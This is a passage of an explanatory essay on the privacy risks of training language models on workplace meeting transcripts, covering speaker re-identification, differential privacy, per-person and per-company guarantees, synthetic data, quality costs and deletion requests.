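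Even if software found and removed every name, a transcript could still contain "the client we lost after the March outage", which anyone in the industry might recognise. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts Bob about her divorce. If a developer deletes all her messages, Bob's messages still reveal the divorce, because he asks her about custody of the children and later tells Charlie. Roller and colleagues' labels only partly cover such indirect clues, because annotators find them hard to mark consistently.

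The way people speak can also identify them. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, gave language models about 200 words from one podcast transcript and 20 remarks from another, and asked whether the same person was speaking. At the setting where false matches and missed matches were equally common, the two strongest models had error rates of 25% to 29%, compared with 50% for guessing. Suppose an attacker wants to identify a speaker in a company's transcript and has samples of how each of its 40 employees talks. At an error rate of 25%, the test would match the right person three times in four, but it would also match about ten colleagues. That wouldn't be enough to identify the speaker, but it might be if the transcript also showed that the speaker was an engineer.

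The models did worse when the researchers cut the unknown excerpt to 50 words, though they still did better than chance. A meeting archive may contain far more text, with hundreds of hours of speech from the same few people. *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, in tests on recorded phone calls, matching improved as the attacker got more remarks from each speaker. Matching can also rely on clues other than topic. *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* (Aggazzotti and Smith, 2025) reports the most accurate matching under the strictest topic controls.

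Aggazzotti and colleagues then had language models rewrite the transcripts, which reduced the attacker's success to about chance. The attacker had not seen any rewritten text beforehand, so one that had might do better. The rewriting also changed the conversation. GPT-5 shortened the average remark from 9.4 tokens to 5.6, and the researchers note that hiding a speaker may require merging remarks or deleting responses such as "uh-huh". Ben's "I mean, it's possible, but we'd have to skip the security test" might become "Possible without the test", which states the same fact without his reluctance.

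De-identification is a particular problem if the aim is to learn who holds power over whom. Roller and colleagues' scheme marks "manager", "boss" and "colleague" as identifying, along with every profession. That makes sense for sharing therapy sessions, but in a meeting it would turn "my manager wants it in March" into "my RELATION wants it in March". If the software also replaced every speaker's name with the same label, nobody could tell that Carla had argued for March before she chose April. A model might still pick up some hints of rank from phrasing, but it couldn't connect them to a person.

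A developer could instead give each person a lasting pseudonym that includes their role, such as "Manager 1" or "Engineer 3". The model could then learn that Engineer 3 usually defers to Manager 1. But this would also help an attacker identify Ben, because the pseudonym links all of his remarks and his role narrows down who he could be.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy is a limit on how much a trained model can depend on any one part of its data. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Let M(D) be the model that results from training on dataset D, and let D′ be a dataset that differs from D in one privacy unit, which might be a record, a person or a company. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

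p(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε p(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Smaller values of ε give stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, examining a model trained with ε = 2 could raise the attacker's estimate to at most 88%, compared with 99.97% for ε = 8. Real leaks are often well below these limits, but the limits hold even against attacks nobody has invented yet.

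Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, describe the usual way of training under such a limit. In each round, the developer draws a random batch of B records and calculates a gradient g for each one, which is the change in the model's weights that the record calls for. The developer then clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a fixed length C:

clip(g) = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖),

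where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. If C is 1 and Carla's surprising remark about Northgate produces a gradient of length 12, clipping cuts it to 1.

Next, the developer adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to each weight's total, divides by B and updates the weights. With σ = 1, the noise in any direction is typically about as large as the biggest push one record can give. That much noise can hide Carla's remark, but if 1,000 records push the same way, their combined push can be about 1,000 times as large as the noise, so the model can still learn what many records have in common.

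Finally, the developer has to account for the total leakage, because every round reveals a little more. Bobocea and Smith (2026), in *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent*, use a version of differential privacy in which a number μ measures the leakage and

μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_T²)

over T rounds. A hundred rounds at 0.1 each add up to 1. Drawing the batches at random can reduce the leakage further, since an attacker doesn't know which rounds used a given record.

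The choice of privacy unit can matter more than ε. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch using differential privacy with ε of at most 2. But the privacy unit was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, about six minutes of meeting talk. An hour-long meeting would fill roughly ten sequences, raising the limit on ε for the whole meeting to 20. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, that limit would guarantee almost nothing about the meeting.

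### When one record belongs to six people

A guarantee for each person is harder to give when people share records. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of an email in which Alice hopes that Bob is recovering well from surgery. If the developer counts the email as Alice's alone, a guarantee for each person doesn't protect Bob's secret. They attribute each record to everyone involved by using a hypergraph. This is a network in which one link can join any number of people. For meetings, each person would be a point, and each meeting would be a link joining everyone who attended.

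In their definition, two datasets differ in one unit if the same people attended the same meetings, but the content of every meeting that one person attended may be different. To achieve this, the developer limits how many records each person appears in. Let x_i be 1 if the developer uses meeting i and 0 otherwise. Then for every person j,

Σ x_i ≤ k,

where the sum runs over the meetings that j attended.

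Suppose Maya and five colleagues all attend the same 50 meetings. If k is 10, the developer can use at most ten of them, because an eleventh would put everyone over the limit. If the dataset already includes seven of Maya's meetings with other teams, the developer can use only three of the 50, even if none of the other five people are in the dataset yet. And if the developer splits each hour-long meeting into 1,024-token records, a single meeting uses up everyone's allowance.

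Raising k to 50 would let the developer use all the meetings but require more noise. If every round uses all the chosen records, the noise grows in proportion to k. The six colleagues would then provide five times as much text, but the noise would also be five times as large, so the developer would gain more by recruiting other teams.

Finding the largest set of records that respects the limit is computationally hard, so Ganesh and colleagues use a shortcut. They sort the records from fewest people to most and accept each one that doesn't put anybody over the limit. This works almost as well as the exact solution but favours small groups. In the example, ten one-to-ones with Maya would exclude all 50 team meetings. Managers tend to attend the most meetings, so the rule would probably discard many meetings that show how a group behaves in front of its boss.

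The researchers tested the method on 1.9 million abstracts from a website for scientific papers, attributing each abstract to all its authors. They fine-tuned a very small language model to fill in missing words. With a limit of three abstracts per author, the shortcut kept about 476,000 of the 1.7 million training abstracts, while the exact solution kept 482,000. To measure the effect of favouring small groups, they also trained on a random selection of the same size with the same noise. The random selection gave noticeably better results, with an improvement at least as large as that from raising ε by about 40%.

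Alternating between abstracts with few and many authors was meant to correct the bias, but on this dataset it worked better to keep as many abstracts as possible and accept the bias. The experiment is somewhat optimistic because the noise was set as if the batches were much larger than they were. Abstracts are also a crude stand-in for meetings, because they are public and co-authors rarely mention each other's private lives in them.

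This definition protects what people discussed but not who met whom. A model trained to predict who talks to whom could reveal that Ben had been meeting a lawyer, even if the developer had replaced every word of those conversations. Full node-level privacy also protects who met whom by requiring the trained model to be nearly the same if Ben and all his records were removed.

In November 2026, Bobocea and Smith published what they describe as the first training method with this guarantee. Their method limits each person's influence in every round, rather than choosing the records once, so that adding or removing one person can change the total only slightly. They used it to train a model with about 27,000 parameters to classify 50,000 Reddit comments. The model was about as accurate as one trained with Ganesh and colleagues' weaker guarantee, but training took about five hours instead of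 nine minutes.

VaultGemma has about 37,000 times as many parameters as the Reddit model. The new method also has to process every record in every round. Its proof covers only records that involve exactly two people, so it could in principle cover Maya's one-to-ones, but not a meeting of six.

### Secrets that belong to a company

Protecting each person doesn't protect a company secret such as Northgate's limit of $2.1 million. Carla mentions the limit in one meeting, Maya repeats it to the finance team, and the team discusses it without either of them. A guarantee for Carla covers only the meetings she attended. If the secret is spread over the records of 20 people, each protected with ε = 2, the guarantee for the whole group is ε = 40, which is too weak to be useful in practice. Brown and colleagues point out that companies routinely share secrets with hundreds of employees and that these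 secrets remain just as sensitive.

The developer could treat each company's whole archive as one privacy unit. During training, it would then clip the archive's combined contribution and add noise of about the same size. Under a strong privacy guarantee, a developer with only one archive, such as the one Google bought from Spirit Airlines, could learn almost nothing from it. With archives from 100 companies, a habit they all shared would stand out clearly from the noise, but one found at only two or three would not. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn how people in general behave in meetings, but it rules out an assistant that knows why one particular company cancelled its project.

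### Synthetic transcripts and rare disagreements

A developer could also train a model to write synthetic transcripts that resemble the real ones, then use only the synthetic ones. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that synthetic data isn't automatically private, because the model that writes it can copy details from the originals. If the developer trains that model with differential privacy, the same protection covers its output and any other model trained on that output, however often engineers read or reuse the transcripts. OSynth's invented meetings avoid the problem because they use no real company's records, but they also aren't based on how real colleagues behave.

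Synthetic transcripts would probably preserve common kinds of disagreement. Thousands of people say "it's possible, but" when they mean no, so the pattern would remain despite the noise. But a junior engineer who refuses to approve a launch in front of the whole board may appear in only a handful of records. Differential privacy limits what the model can learn from so few records, whether they contain a private fact that should stay hidden or a rare kind of behaviour worth learning.

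Nobody seems to have tested how differentially private training affects what a model learns from meetings. The nearest evidence comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues taught the small model GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. They passed over the data 15 times and varied how often each fact appeared per pass. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. With ε of 13 or less, which gives stronger privacy, the model learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times in all.

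Under these conditions, a model has more difficulty learning an isolated fact than a way of objecting, which resembles much that it has already read. The experiment used few facts and one old model, so the exact thresholds don't carry over to meetings, but it suggests that a kind of disagreement might need to appear in a great many records for a model to learn it.

Ramesh and colleagues also found that private training spreads the model's probability over more possible words, including wrong ones, so the model makes more false statements. A private model of meetings might still write a scene in which the engineer refuses, but with reasons drawn from its earlier training data. The developer might not notice, because perplexity doesn't always reveal the problem. On many of the science topics the researchers tested, the private model had lower perplexity, but the ordinary model was more accurate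 on average.

### What privacy costs in quality

VaultGemma gives a direct picture of the cost of private pretraining. Sinha and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2 from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
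| Reasoning about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers conclude that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. But they found no memorisation when they prompted VaultGemma, which was trained privately, with the openings of about a million training passages, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested showed some.

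The gap is smallest on social situations, but this is weak evidence of how the models would handle meetings. The test offers three answers to each question, so guessing would score 33, and neither small model does much better. Gemma 3 also had different training data. Ramesh and colleagues made a closer comparison with a Gemma 2 model that was twice VaultGemma's size but trained on the same mixture of text. When the models wrote about recent scientific topics, 50% of the Gemma 2 model's claims were correct, compared with 40% of VaultGemma's.

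A developer would more likely start from an ordinary model and use private training only for the meetings. This preserves the model's existing knowledge, but the model may learn little from the new text. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that weren't in its original training data, including some on recent AI products. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about those products were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 37.7%, but private fine-tuning gave 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. These guarantees protected only 512 tokens at a time, or about three minutes of a meeting.

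Weakening the privacy guarantee may not help much either. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned two small Gemma models with differential privacy, raising ε from 3 to 8 recovered only a small part of the lost quality.

Meeting collections are also small for private training, which works best with very large batches because the noise is then spread over more records. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. Split into sequences of the same length, all 99,500 hours of meetings that Defined.ai advertises would fill only two batches, and a limit on each person's appearances could remove most of that data.

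### The case for using only public text

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train general language models only on text that people meant for the public. They draw on the theory of contextual integrity to argue that software for removing private details can't tell which remarks are private without understanding the setting. Differential privacy protects a unit of data that the developer has to define in advance, such as one person's records, but secrets pass from one person's records to another's. They also doubt that consent can solve the problem, because even experts can't say exactly what a model will reveal, and people can't give permission for what someone else told them in confidence.

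By their standard, it isn't enough for text to be available online, which rules out the Enron emails.

Defenders of private training can answer some of these objections. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2022, when user-level guarantees usually treated a message as belonging only to its writer. Ganesh and colleagues' method also protects the other people in the conversation, so it would cover Bob's reply to Alice about custody. It wouldn't cover what Bob later tells Charlie unless the developer also attributed records to the people they mention, which would use up everyone's allowance faster. A company-wide guarantee covers secrets that circulate inside one firm. Collective ownership of work data would let staff decide together whether to consent, although Northgate would still have no say.

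Defenders can also argue that Brown and colleagues set too strict a standard by wanting a guarantee that private information can never appear, or be inferred, outside its intended setting. People don't meet that standard either, and society still lets consultants and lawyers carry general lessons from one client to the next. A provably small amount of leakage may be acceptable in exchange for a better model.

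This reply is sound in principle but hard to use today. It depends on guarantees that cover whole people or whole companies, and those guarantees remove most of what distinguishes private meetings from public ones. Weaker guarantees keep more of the content but don't answer the objection. For general-purpose models, Brown and colleagues have the better case until someone shows that a model trained with a strong guarantee still learns something useful about private deliberation.

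Their case is weaker for a model that stays inside the company. As a promising middle ground, they suggest training a model on public text and then adapting it to a user's private data for that user alone. A company would need a separate model for each group of people allowed to hear the same things, because Carla shouldn't learn what Ben told Maya in a one-to-one. A retrieval system can enforce these limits more simply by checking who is asking before it searches the transcripts.

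### Deletion requests

If an employee leaves and asks the company to delete their transcripts, removing them from the archive won't change a model that has already trained on them. Brown and colleagues note that such a model can become an archive of text that no longer exists elsewhere. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without those transcripts. This takes less computation if the developer added the meetings in fine-tuning and kept a copy of the model from before that stage.

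Differential privacy makes deletion less urgent. If the developer trained with a strong guarantee for each person, the model is already close to what it would have been if entirely different text had replaced Ben's meetings. The transcripts themselves are harder to deal with, because each also belongs to his colleagues. Deleting only Ben's lines would leave Maya's question, "So we skip the test?", and Carla's answer.
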